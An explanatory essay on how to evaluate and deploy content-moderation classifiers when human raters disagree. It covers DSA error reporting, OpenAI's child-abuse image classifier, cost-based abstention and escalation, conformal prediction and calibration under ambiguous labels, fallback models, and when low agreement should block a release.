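The Board has not reported any findings yet. Confidential access should let it see more than the averages in a press statement, but readers can judge its conclusions only if its report explains who set the reference labels and how often they disagreed.

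### The error rates European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest platforms to publish regular reports that include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Platforms must also report how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed. Article 42 requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language.

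That breakdown could test part of the Meta employees' complaint for languages such as Hungarian or Greek. It doesn't cover Arabic, Turkish or Swahili, because none of them is an official EU language.

The Act doesn't define an error, so platforms can measure quite different things. The platform with 10,000 removals and 650 appeals might report an error rate of 10 percent from an audit or 2 percent from reversals, and a reader would need to know which before comparing it with a rival. The Act also doesn't require a comparable error rate for human reviewers, which would show whether replacing them was an improvement.

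Its rules on appeals are firmer. Platforms must have qualified staff supervise the handling of complaints and may not decide them by automation alone. Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, although its decision doesn't bind the platform. These rules ensure that a person reviews the disputed decision, which helps most with clear mistakes.

### A documented launch

OpenAI's new classifier for images of child sexual abuse is a better-documented case. OpenAI developed it with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US nonprofit that receives reports of such material, and released it free to vetted organizations on November 16, 2026. The model card, OpenAI (2026), has separate sections on definitions, offline evaluation, online evaluation, the choice of launch version and known limitations. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a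 Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls it the first model card ever published for a classifier of this kind. ROOST, which makes free safety tools, isn't a neutral observer because it worked with OpenAI on the launch, but the list of contents alone is more than most developers offer.

The offline test can measure how much abuse the classifier misses because it uses material whose status people have already established, in this case access-controlled data from past cases. The live test measures how many flags are right on ordinary traffic. It provides little information about misses if people review only flagged images, as OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) described the company's practice a year earlier. Precision from the offline test won't carry over to live traffic because abuse is far rarer there, which the model card explains, according to ROOST.

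Definitions come first because they determine what either test can count. For instance, countries differ on whether a drawing is illegal, so reviewers under different laws could give the same image opposite labels even if each applied their own rule correctly.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated its new classifier would flag 48 percent fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Each flag would be about 1.9 times as likely to be correct, since there would be about as many correct flags among 52 percent as many flagged images.

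This is a fairly persuasive case for a launch, because imperfect labels can still be good enough to compare two tools unless the reviewers' mistakes favor one of them. But the headline figures don't include the starting precision. Precision could have risen from 10 to 19 percent or from 45 to 86 percent, which would require very different numbers of reviewers. Both tools could also find "the same number of abusive images" and miss the same ones.

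Nor is the result guaranteed elsewhere. The images came from ChatGPT, and other services may see different results, notes AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026). Three early partners each reported a different kind of number:

| Partner | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material | Precision at a high threshold |
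| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often a flag led to a penalty |
| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations | Recall for one kind of image |

These three figures do not measure the same kind of accuracy. For example, a flag may have led to no ban because it was wrong or because the reviewer chose another response.

The most troubling disclosure is that the classifier protects some children less well than others. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the classifier's main signal detected 61.3 percent of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups. The share of images it missed was therefore two and a half to four times as high for Black children. ROOST adds that the classifier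 also performed worse on images of the youngest children, and that OpenAI had not yet tested it on video.

Rodriguez and colleagues say that the gap matters in practice if the test set resembles real cases, and that US racial categories are a poor measure of what people look like. A gap of at least 23 points is still too large to dismiss. They praise OpenAI for publishing it and argue that rival classifiers, whose makers publish nothing comparable, probably have similar gaps.

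OpenAI limits what a flag can do. To get access, an organization must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, and OpenAI says that a score alone can't establish that an image shows abuse. Trained reviewers may still disagree about an image, perhaps because the person's age is unclear, but they can do so before anyone files a report. A false flag then takes up a reviewer's time and causes them some distress. Human review doesn't protect against misses, because reviewers never see images the classifier passes, so the 61.3 percent is more serious than a similar shortfall in precision would be.

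## Abstention and escalation

OpenAI expects organizations that use its image classifier to have people review the images it flags. The company with the self-harm filter could give its reviewers less work by sending them only the outputs on which an automatic decision is risky. The filter would abstain on those outputs, meaning it would make no automatic decision, and the company would escalate them to a person or body with authority to decide. This helps only if the filter abstains on the right outputs and the reviewers decide better than the two raters did.

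### When a review is worth its cost

The standard rule for abstention comes from pattern recognition, where C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and rejected items in 1970. The simplest version treats all errors as equally costly, but it extends easily to unequal costs. If p is the probability that an output is harmful, the expected costs are

leave it up: C_miss × p

remove it: C_alarm × (1 − p)

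escalate it: C_review

The company should leave the output up, remove it or escalate it for review, whichever has the lowest expected loss. If p is the probability that the output is unsafe, escalating has a lower expected loss than leaving it up when p is above C_review / C_miss, and a lower expected loss than removing it when p is below 1 − C_review / C_alarm. For example, if the loss is 10 for a miss, 2 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a review, the company should escalate when p is between 0.05 and 0.75.

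| Probability of harm | Leave up | Remove | Escalate | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.96 | 0.50 | Leave up |
| 0.17 | 1.70 | 1.66 | 0.50 | Escalate |
| 0.50 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Escalate |
| 0.90 | 9.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Remove |

Review reduces expected loss the most when the probability of harm is about 0.17, where leaving the output up and removing it have equal expected loss. It helps much less at 0.50, because misses are weighted five times as heavily as false alarms here and wrongly removing the output would be a fairly minor error.

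A shortage of reviewers in effect raises the cost of a review. At a cost of 1, the range for escalation shrinks to 0.10–0.50, and at 1.5 it shrinks to 0.15–0.25. Above about 1.67, no review is worthwhile. A company short of reviewers should therefore stop reviewing outputs near 0.50 well before it stops reviewing those near 0.17.

The rule assumes that p is accurate and that reviewers are always right. For a contested output, the meaning of p is also unclear. Yadav uses the share of raters who called an item toxic as p, and cautions that the results are then expected costs by those raters' standards, not rates of objective error.

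### What the statistical methods guarantee

A coverage-risk curve shows how much accuracy a classifier gains by abstaining. The tester ranks outputs by how certain the classifier is, lets it decide only the most certain ones, and plots its error rate on those against coverage, the share of outputs it decides. In world C, for example, careful people split evenly on 120 of the 1,000 outputs. Measured against one rater's labels, a filter that gets every clear output right will still be wrong on about 60 of the contested ones, an error rate of about 6 percent at full coverage. Abstaining on only the 120 contested outputs lowers the error rate to zero at 88 percent coverage, while abstaining on 120 random outputs leaves it at about 6 percent.

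The curve is a good test of whether a filter abstains on the right outputs, but it gives no guarantee about future traffic. It also depends on the reference labels being correct. In the example, the whole improvement comes from abstaining on outputs whose labels were arbitrary.

A second approach, learning to defer, trains the classifier and the abstention rule together, using records of what reviewers decided on the same items. The system learns to send an output to a reviewer when the reviewer is likely to do better, rather than whenever the output is hard to classify, because a review wastes money if the reviewer would also be guessing. In 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag published a training objective that provably leads to the best division of labour between classifier and reviewers, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

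"Best" here means best according to the reference labels. If the reviewers supplied those labels, the reviewers will look infallible and the system will defer to them too often. The company would need labels from someone else, such as a senior panel, and would have to assume that its reviewers will keep deciding as they did in the records.

Conformal prediction gives each output a set of plausible labels. If the set contains both "harmful" and "safe", the output goes to a person. The company could build the sets as follows:

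1. Take 1,000 labelled outputs that played no part in training, and note the probability the filter gave to each one's reference label.
2. To include the right label 90 percent of the time, find the 100th lowest of these probabilities. Suppose it is 0.30.
3. For each new output, include every label with a probability of at least 0.30.

An output with a 0.60 probability of harm gets both labels, because "safe" has 0.40. An output with a 0.80 probability gets only "harmful".

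*Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues, 2023) sets out the guarantee that the prediction set will include the reference label at least 90 percent of the time, however poor the classifier. The guarantee holds only if the new outputs and the 1,000 labelled ones are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same traffic.

The guarantee is an average over all outputs, which makes it weak for a rare harm. Each of the company's raters called 93 percent of outputs safe, so a filter that labeled every output safe would meet a 90 percent guarantee without catching any harmful ones. The usual remedy is to set a separate cut-off for each label. With only 70 harmful outputs, the cut-off for "harmful" would be the seventh-lowest score, so a few unusual outputs could change it a lot.

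If the reference labels are majority votes, the guarantee covers only the vote. When 55 percent of raters call an output harmful, the prediction set {harmful} counts as correct even though 45 percent disagree. Stutz and colleagues tested this on photographs of skin conditions, which experts often diagnose differently. Sets designed to include the right diagnosis 72 percent of the time fell about 10 percent short when measured against the experts' own opinions. The researchers closed the gap by drawing labels at random from the experts' opinions on each case instead of using the vote. Even then, the guarantee covers what experts would say rather than the truth. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, a 2024 paper, acknowledges that matching expert annotations is the best anyone can hope for when the truth is unavailable.

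Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, adapt the method to online comments. Their model predicts both toxicity and how much raters will disagree, on a scale from 0 (unanimous) to 1 (evenly split). A 60–40 split scores 0.8 and a 95–5 split scores 0.1. A comment goes to a moderator if the toxic and non-toxic labels both remain plausible, or if the predicted disagreement exceeds a threshold that the moderators set.

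Moderators would have to set the threshold carefully. The study used comments with at least ten raters each, and most had a disagreement score above 0.4, which means at least a fifth of raters were in the minority. A threshold of 0.4 could send most such comments to a person.

### Why low confidence misses contested outputs

Many systems abstain when the classifier's score is close to 0.5. This rule can miss outputs that raters disagree about, because the classifier's scores for them can be far from 0.5. One reason is training on majority votes. An output that 60 percent of raters call harmful gets the same training label as one that all of them call harmful, so the classifier can learn to score both near 1.

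Yadav's October 2026 audit tested this on 142,658 online comments, each with a known share of raters who found it toxic. The audited system, an inexpensive commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities, gave a 0.96 probability of toxicity to a comment thanking someone for "demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain". Only 59 percent of raters called that comment toxic.

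Yadav measured how well the model's uncertainty identified the quarter of comments with the most disagreement. The uncertainty scored an AUROC of 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC is the same measure as the AUC used to score the retina models. Yadav also asked the model six narrower questions about each comment, such as whether it was an insult, a threat or an attack on someone's identity. Averaging the model's uncertainty across the six answers raised the score to 0.75.

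The results reversed when the aim was to avoid serious errors. Yadav set the penalty at 5 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a review, and averaged the penalty over every level of coverage.

| How the system chose comments for review | Finding human disagreement (higher is better) | Average cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own uncertainty | 0.46 | 0.504 |
| Uncertainty over six narrower questions | 0.75 | 0.542 |
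| Random choice | 0.50 | 0.546 |
| Best possible choice | – | 0.417 |

The reject rule explains the reversal. With these costs, removing a comment that half the raters find toxic has an expected cost of 0.5, the same as a review, so sending it to a person saves nothing. Review saves the most on comments with a probability of being toxic of about 0.17, as in the company's example.

The model's own uncertainty identified such comments partly by luck, because the model overestimates toxicity. A model score of 0.5 corresponded to a corrected probability of about 0.24, which happens to be close to 0.17. After Yadav corrected the scores, reviewing the comments nearest 0.5 was slightly worse than choosing at random. Applying the reject rule directly to the corrected scores gave a cost of 0.505, which was as good as using the model's own uncertainty and didn't depend on luck.

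Splitting the question doesn't always work. Three other questions, about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person, scored only 0.52 together. The six questions that had worked also scored 0.52 on another hate-speech collection. Splitting is also unnecessary for some classifiers. On a smaller sample, two toxicity models trained on this kind of comment scored 0.75 and 0.77 using their own uncertainty. The company would have to test its filter on outputs with several ratings each to learn whether the filter needs the split questions.

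The reject rule also needs accurate probabilities. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the outputs to which it assigns a 0.8 probability of harm are harmful. Developers often correct an overconfident classifier with temperature scaling, which divides its raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. A larger constant makes the probabilities less extreme.

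Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show that fitting this constant to majority votes makes it too small, because a majority vote treats a 70–30 split as if the raters had all agreed. In an artificial example with one group of items that split raters 70 to 30, the usual correction reduced the calibration error measured against votes from 3.3 to 1.1 percent, but increased the error measured against individual labels from 6.3 to 9.6 percent.

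The remedy needs only one label per item, chosen at random, in place of the vote. When Tao and colleagues fitted the constant this way on a set of small photographs with about 51 labels each, the error fell from 4.3 to about 1.5 percent, as low as when they used all the labels. On pairs of sentences with 100 labels each, it fell from 10.6 to 2.8 percent for one of the two models tested. The other two datasets used simulated labels, and none of the four concerned harm, but the reasoning applies to any vote.

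For the company, this could decide whether a person reviews an output. If 60 percent of people would call an output harmful, a well-calibrated filter would score it at 0.60, and the reject rule would send it to a reviewer. A filter fitted to votes might score it at 0.95 and block it automatically. The company already has two labels for every output in its test set and should keep both when it calibrates the filter.

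### Using the reasons behind a disagreement

Another way to find contested items is to have several language models judge each item and see how they disagree. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) instructed five copies of the same model to focus on different concerns: harm, context, community norms, free expression and the law. Each copy decided whether to keep or remove a post and wrote a justification.

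The researchers then sorted 1,000 posts by whether at least four of the five copies agreed and by how similar their justifications were. In their view, similar reasons with opposite decisions may indicate a conflict of values, since the copies identified the same considerations but weighed them differently. One such post complained that "these people" had lost touch with reality and were destroying everything. The copies focused on harm and community norms chose to remove it, while those focused on free expression and the law chose to keep it.

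| Justifications | Decisions | Posts | Average human disagreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | Same | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Split | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Split | 127 | 0.81 |

This method scored 0.72 at finding the posts that human raters disagreed on most. Using only the differences between justifications scored 0.68, and using a single copy's stated confidence scored 0.61. A classifier trained on 200 examples of human disagreement did about as well as this method, at 0.73. Yadav's hate-speech test, where splitting the question had failed, used the same collection of posts but with different samples and measures of disagreement.

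The gain over the simpler methods is modest, and most of it may come from the split decisions alone. The copies split on 762 of the 1,000 posts, so a platform that reviewed every split would save little work. Reviewing only the 127 splits with similar justifications would be manageable but would miss many posts that divide people. Oddly, posts on which the copies agreed for similar reasons divided people more than posts on which they agreed for different reasons. With only 41 posts in that group, the result may be chance, but it gives little support for deciding such posts automatically.

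Written justifications may not reflect how a model reached its decision, and similar justifications don't prove a conflict of values. Readers of the post about "these people" could not tell who they were, so missing context could explain the split just as well. Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge both problems and did not test the method with professional moderators. The method also needs five model calls per post, which is a lot for a filter that must check every chatbot answer.

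### Milder actions

The reject rule allows only three actions, and a chatbot has no time for a review before it answers. If the company reviews an answer an hour after showing it, the review can improve the guideline or prompt a follow-up, but the user has already read the answer. The company therefore needs an action that is less drastic than blocking and works within seconds.

One option is to add a third label. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of free safety classifiers that label content safe, unsafe or controversial. "Controversial" covers content whose harmfulness depends on context or may be judged differently across applications. Each developer can treat such content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

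The Qwen team compared a mid-sized version with an otherwise similar classifier that had only two labels. The scores are F1, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test set | Two labels | Three labels, strict | Three labels, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis (stricter definition of harm) | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation (more permissive) | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |

The third label helps a developer who knows how strict their policy is, but choosing the wrong mode gives worse results than having no third label. The report's headline averages use whichever mode scored better on each test set, but a developer would have to choose a mode in advance.

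The "controversial" label also doesn't directly measure human disagreement. The team trained models on differently balanced mixtures of safe and unsafe examples, then marked an item as controversial when the models' predictions conflicted. This finds items near the boundary, where a small change in the training data can reverse the decision. People will disagree about some of these items, but others will only be hard for the models. The company could check how often people disagree by having 20 people label a few hundred "controversial" outputs.

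A warning is another mild action. Suppose that adding a notice with a helpline number annoys users, which counts as a loss of 0.2, and prevents half of the harm from a bad answer. Its expected loss is 0.2 + 5p, compared with 10p for leaving the answer alone and 2(1 − p) for removing it. If no reviewer is available, a warning has the lowest expected loss when p is between 0.04 and about 0.26. The one-half is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. A notice that prevented only a tenth of the harm would never be the best choice, so the company would have to measure the effect on real users.

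A chatbot developer can also send the query to a different model. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If classifiers detect a request related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is notified. Anthropic made the classifiers cautious and said they would sometimes flag harmless requests. The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Outside developers using Anthropic's API receive a refusal unless they turn the fallback on.

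A developer can be this cautious because an answer from a slightly weaker model is a smaller loss than no answer. If the fallback reduces the loss per false alarm from 2 to 0.2 and still prevents the harm, the threshold for acting without a reviewer falls from 0.17 to about 0.02.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The company then rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice, produced new training data and retrained it. In August 2026 it reported that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85 percent in its tests. Fable 5 now handles most questions about symptoms and lab results, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model (Opus 5 as of August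 2026).

This is a good example of releasing a crude classifier because its action is mild, then narrowing it. The 85 percent figure is for fallbacks and doesn't show how many dangerous queries the narrower classifier now misses. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic said its classifiers would still block some benign or borderline uses.

The self-harm company could copy the design with a different fallback. Opus is a safer fallback for biology questions because it is less able to explain how to make something dangerous, but a weaker model could easily give a distressed teenager worse advice. The company would need a more careful fallback, such as a model with stricter instructions or an answer that clinicians wrote in advance. The 16-year-old would then get wound-care advice and a suggestion to talk to a trusted adult, whichever rater was right about the original answer.

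### How many reviews

The company's raters split on 6 percent of outputs. If live traffic were similar, a million outputs a day would mean 60,000 reviews. At two minutes each, those reviews would take 2,000 hours, which would require more than 330 people reviewing for six hours every day. Having two people review each output would double the hours and the number of reviewers.

The true number could be much smaller. If the company's 1,000 outputs represented only the difficult part of its traffic, and there were ten plainly harmless outputs for every difficult one, there would be about 5,500 splits a day. The company needs a random sample of live traffic to find out.

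Both figures hold only if the company knows which outputs would split its raters. It has to predict this, and the available methods are not very accurate. Suppose its predictions were as good as the 0.75 in Yadav's audit, and the uncertainty scores of split and agreed outputs followed bell curves of equal width. Reviewing the 60,000 highest-scoring outputs would then catch only about 14,000 of the 60,000 splits. To find 80 percent of them, the company would have to review about 476,000 outputs a day, nearly half of its traffic.

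A change in how users write can also overwhelm reviewers. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) trained a hate-speech classifier on English and set its thresholds to minimize reviews while keeping errors within fixed limits. They then gave it the same 3,017 posts in English, a Tamil-English mix, and Tamil.

| Version of the posts | Sent to review | Hateful posts allowed | Harmless posts flagged |
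|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13.8% | 4.0% | 6.9% |
| Tamil–English mixture | 29.7% | 1.1% | 10.4% |
| Tamil | 63.7% | 0.9% | 6.0% |

The classifier allowed one harmless example, the statement that Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group, in English but flagged it in a mix of English and Tamil. Counting only the hateful posts it allowed makes the classifier seem to perform better on text it interprets less accurately. In practice, people have to review the additional flagged posts, and users who write in Tamil wait longer for a decision.

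Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues tried reviewing every post on which the English and mixed versions led to different actions. This reduced the share of hateful posts allowed to 0.3 percent and the share of harmless posts flagged to 4.6 percent, but the review rate rose to 35.5 percent. Software produced the mixed posts, and the classifier was old and small, so the exact figures won't apply to a modern filter. A modern filter will still face the broader problem, because both thresholds and conformal guarantees depend on new traffic resembling the data used to set them.

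If reviewers can't keep up, outputs wait in a queue and a default action applies to them in the meantime. On a busy day, that default may determine what happens to more outputs than the reviewers do, so the company should choose it as carefully as it chooses the thresholds.

### Reviewers who disagree as the raters did

The reject rule gave a review a fixed cost of 0.5, as if the reviewer were always right. If a reviewer flags a share s of harmful outputs and a share f of safe ones, the expected cost of escalation becomes

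C_review + C_miss × p × (1 − s) + C_alarm × (1 − p) × f

If reviewers are like the raters in world A, who catch 89 percent of harmful outputs, the range in which escalation is worthwhile shrinks from 0.05–0.75 to about 0.06–0.47. If they are like the raters in world B, who catch 63 percent, it shrinks to about 0.08–0.26.

The difference is larger for the 60 outputs on which two raters have already disagreed. About 10 of these are harmful in world A and 47 in world B. The company could leave them all up, block them all, or have a third reviewer, no better than the first two, decide each one. For world C, where careful people are evenly divided, the table counts each output as half harmful.

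| Total cost for the 60 split outputs | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave all up | 100 | 465 | 300 |
| Block all | 100 | 27 | 60 |
| One more reviewer decides each | 44 | 201 | 210 |

In world A, adding a reviewer is well worthwhile because a third opinion corrects most of the slips. In world B, the reviewer again misses more than a third of the harm, and blocking everything leads to a far smaller loss. In world C, the reviewer's choice is a coin toss, so review can't beat the better of the two automatic actions, and it adds 0.5 to the loss each time. Unlike in breast screening, no later test will show who was right.

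Yadav describes escalation as a shift of authority or liability, which may not recover any objective truth. Such a shift can still be worthwhile, as with appeals and the Oversight Board. But people who disagree with one another would treat similar cases inconsistently if they made 60,000 separate decisions a day.

A better use of authority is to escalate the question behind a group of outputs. Raters will often split over the same few issues, such as whether the chatbot must urge a minor to tell an adult. The company could collect several examples of each issue, have clinicians and the policy owner decide it once, and add the ruling to the guideline. Raters can then label new examples under the revised guideline to train the filter. If agreement improves, those outputs no longer need a reviewer. If careful raters still split after a clear ruling, the company can give those outputs the fallback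 answer and keep the filter from blocking them or triggering anything more serious.

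## When disagreement justifies blocking a classifier

The company could adopt a simple rule and refuse to release any filter until its raters agree. The argument for such a rule has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer should release a classifier only with evidence that its error rate is acceptable.
2. That evidence requires trustworthy labels.
3. Low agreement shows that the labels are not trustworthy.
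4. So a developer should not release a classifier when its raters' agreement is low.

The argument puts the burden of proof on the developer, who knows the most about the filter and gains the most from releasing it. It also gives a definite answer when a team with a deadline would be tempted to explain the disagreement away. But each premise is too strong, and weaker versions don't support a general ban.

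### Acceptable compared with what?

A classifier with a high error rate can still be much better than the alternative. If the company has no other filter, blocking this one's deployment lets every dangerous answer about self-harm reach the user.

Someone who favors the rule could object that almost any filter looks good compared with no filter. This is partly right. Suppose a miss is weighted 10 and a false alarm 2, as in the escalation examples. A filter then beats no filter whenever more than one in six of its flags is correct, so it could block nearly five good answers for every harmful one and still be better than nothing. But the comparison does rule some filters out. One that flagged 60 of the 1,000 outputs at random would do worse than no filter in both world A, where 50 outputs are harmful, and world B, where 100 are.

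Another reply is that a company is more responsible for harm it causes than for harm it fails to prevent. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a social platform, where users write the posts and the platform removes harmful ones. It is much less persuasive for a chatbot, because the company's own model writes the dangerous answer.

A better premise is that developers should have evidence that the classifier will do better than whatever they would otherwise use.

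### How good the labels have to be

Labels that are too poor to give an exact error rate may still be good enough to show whether a filter is better than none. At the costs above, the new filter beats no filter if more than 10 of its 60 flags are correct. In both worlds, an output that both raters called harmful is at least 98 percent likely to be harmful. So if both raters called at least 11 of the flagged outputs harmful, the company can expect the filter to beat no filter, even without knowing which world it is in.

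Choosing between two reasonably good classifiers requires better labels, because the labels can change which one looks better, as they did in the toxicity tests described earlier.

The labels a developer needs also depend on what the classifier is for. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates deciding which outputs to suppress from estimating how common a harm is. The company's raters each flagged 70 outputs, so either rater's labels would give the same estimate of how common harmful answers are. But a filter that copied rater A would block 30 answers that rater B would allow, and allow 30 that B would block.

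### Rules that don't need consensus

Low agreement is less damaging when somebody has the authority to settle what the rule means. For example, under *Part 11 Supplementary and general* of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, a platform should treat content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that all the elements of an offence are present and no reasonable grounds to infer a successful defence. The platform must decide even when two moderators disagree about a post. Ofcom, the online safety regulator, can consider whether the platform followed this approach, including when software made the judgment.

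*Crowdsourcing annotations for harmful content classifiers* (Chakraborti, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot in India for the Global Partnership on AI in which citizens label political posts. The researchers accept that legal definitions of what platforms must remove take priority over the citizens' labels.

A vague rule is still hard to apply when it comes from an authority. Two careful moderators could apply "reasonable grounds to infer" to the same post and reach different answers. If raters still disagree after a ruling, their labels don't reliably reflect it. The company should therefore measure agreement again on new outputs after each ruling.

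### When only some categories are in dispute

A low overall kappa may come from a small part of the guideline. Suppose the company sorts its 1,000 outputs into two groups, according to whether the user asked about methods of self-harm or about getting help:

| | Methods | Getting help | All outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters: harmful | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Raters split | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Both raters: safe | 560 | 340 | 900 |
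| Kappa | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

If the disagreements in each group were evenly divided between items only one rater flagged and items only the other did, the 95 percent interval for methods runs from about 0.84 to 0.98. For getting help it runs from about −0.11 to 0.33, so the raters may agree no more often than by chance. The overall figure of 0.54 describes neither group well. Blocking a filter for answers about methods because raters disagree about when a teenager should tell an adult would be wasteful.

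A team might keep dividing its data until some category looks good, but with 20 small categories, a few will probably show high agreement by luck. The team should choose the categories before it sees the labels, or confirm the result on new outputs.

The filter also has to sort live outputs into the same categories. The company can sort by the user's question, which is usually easier than judging the answer. Conversations that cover both subjects should go in the category with lower agreement.

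### Comparing the company's options

The company's choice depends on what it is using now. Suppose it has a new filter that flags 60 of the 1,000 outputs and an old one that flags 120. The raters' labels on the flagged outputs are as follows:

| | Both raters: harmful | Raters split | Both raters: safe | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New filter | 37 | 23 | 0 | 60 |
| Old filter | 39 | 39 | 42 | 120 |

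To estimate how many flags are correct, the company can multiply each count by the share of such outputs that are harmful. For outputs that divided the raters, that share is about 17 percent in world A and 78 percent in world B. The new filter's 60 flags include about 40 harmful outputs in world A and 55 in world B. The old filter's 120 flags include about 45 in world A and 70 in world B. These estimates assume that a filter is no better than average at finding the harmful outputs within each column, so they may be too low for a good filter.

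With a miss at 10 and a false alarm at 2, the costs per 1,000 outputs are:

| | World A: misses, false alarms | World A: cost | World B: misses, false alarms | World B: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 50, 0 | 500 | 100, 0 | 1,000 |
| Old filter | 5, 75 | 200 | 30, 50 | 400 |
| New filter | 10, 20 | 140 | 45, 5 | 460 |

The new filter is far better than no filter in both worlds, so the disagreement shouldn't block a first release. But it beats the old filter only in world A, so if the company already has the old filter, the disagreement is a good reason to keep the old one for now.

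No cut-off for kappa could allow the first release and also block the replacement. Kappa is 0.54 whether or not an old filter exists, so a minimum of 0.667 would block both and a minimum of 0.4 would allow both. A cut-off is still useful because a company can set it in advance and can't easily argue its way around it. The company can get some of the same protection by writing down its costs before it tests the filters.

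If the two worlds seem equally likely, the new and old filters have the same expected cost, 300 per 1,000 outputs, which is a reason to get more labels before switching. As shown earlier, having a third rater label the 60 splits would reveal which world the company is in. It could then pick the new filter in world A and the old one in world B, for an expected cost of 270. At 0.5 per label, the 60 labels would cost 30, which the company would recover within 1,000 outputs. The block on the replacement might last only a few days.

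The result depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm:

| A miss is worth | Cheaper filter in world A | Cheaper filter in world B |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 3 false alarms | New | New |
| Between 3 and 11 false alarms | New | Old |
| More than 11 false alarms | Old | Old |

The company's ratio of 5 falls in the range where the disagreement affects the choice. People who can't agree on an exact ratio may still agree that it is above 11. If they do, they can keep the old filter without settling the labels.

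A milder action can have the same effect. If the company replaced flagged answers with ones that clinicians had written in advance, the loss from a false alarm might be only 0.2, which would raise the ratio to 50. The total loss would then be 65 in world A and 310 in world B with the old filter, compared with 104 and 451 with the new one. The old filter catches more harm in both worlds, and its extra false alarms would hardly matter.

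More labels won't help if the outputs are contested, as in world C, where 10 outputs are plainly harmful and careful people split evenly on another 120. The downsides of each filter then depend on what the policy owner decides. The figures below assume that both filters catch the 10 plainly harmful outputs.

| | Contested answers count as safe | Contested answers count as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 1,300 |
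| Old filter | about 220 | about 590 |
| New filter | 100 | 700 |

The new filter is never worse than no filter, but it is no better if contested answers count as safe. Whether it should replace the old filter depends entirely on the ruling about those answers, so the company should get that ruling before deciding.

### A proposal for when to block

The comparison suggests five conditions that could justify a block, though these are a proposal rather than an established standard. Each applies to a particular use of the classifier, so a developer may still be able to release it for other uses.

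| Condition | What to block | What would lift the block |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement is near chance | Automatic action in that category | Better agreement on new items under a rewritten guideline |
| The best choice changes between plausible labels | Replacement of the current safeguard | More labels, or a ruling on the contested items |
| A wrong flag does lasting damage | That penalty | Human confirmation by reviewers who agree with one another |
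| Errors fall mainly on one group | Uses that leave the group worse off than the fallback would | Evidence that the group is better off with the classifier |
| Nobody can challenge a decision | Anything more serious than a warning or a substitute answer | A working appeal, plus regular checks by the developer |

Chance-level agreement between raters justifies blocking a classifier, unless facts can replace the raters' opinions for that category. Agreement this low was one reason the American Psychiatric Association dropped its proposed mixed anxiety-depressive diagnosis.

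If the company already has the old filter, its choice depends on which labels it uses. The developer should test only labels that someone could reasonably defend, because almost any choice will change under labels that are absurd enough.

False alarms do more harm when a flag has lasting consequences. If a flag triggered a message to the user's parents, a false alarm might count as 50 units of harm instead of 2. The new filter would then cause 1,100 units of harm in world A, more than twice as much as having no filter. In world B it would cause 700, still less than the 1,000 with no filter. Whether even a first release is justified would therefore depend on which world the company is in, so the company should not send the messages to parents. It could still use the same filter to substitute a safer answer.

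An average error rate can hide errors that fall mostly on one group. If a tenth of harmful answers are in one language, a filter could miss 60 percent of those and about 16 percent of the rest, yet miss only 20 percent overall. Blocking the filter would still hurt speakers of that language if the fallback misses even more. Likewise, withdrawing OpenAI's image classifier because of its lower detection rate for Black children would help them only if the replacement detected more. False alarms are different, because a group whose harmless messages are constantly blocked may well be better off without the filter.

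When users have no way to appeal a blocked answer, the company can at least tell them that it withheld one and let them ask for a review. Few are likely to ask, so the company also needs to check a random sample of blocked answers itself.

While a block is in place, the company can run the classifier in shadow mode and collect the missing labels. It should also set a date to reconsider the block, because the fallback may be doing harm.

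### When a narrow or full release is enough

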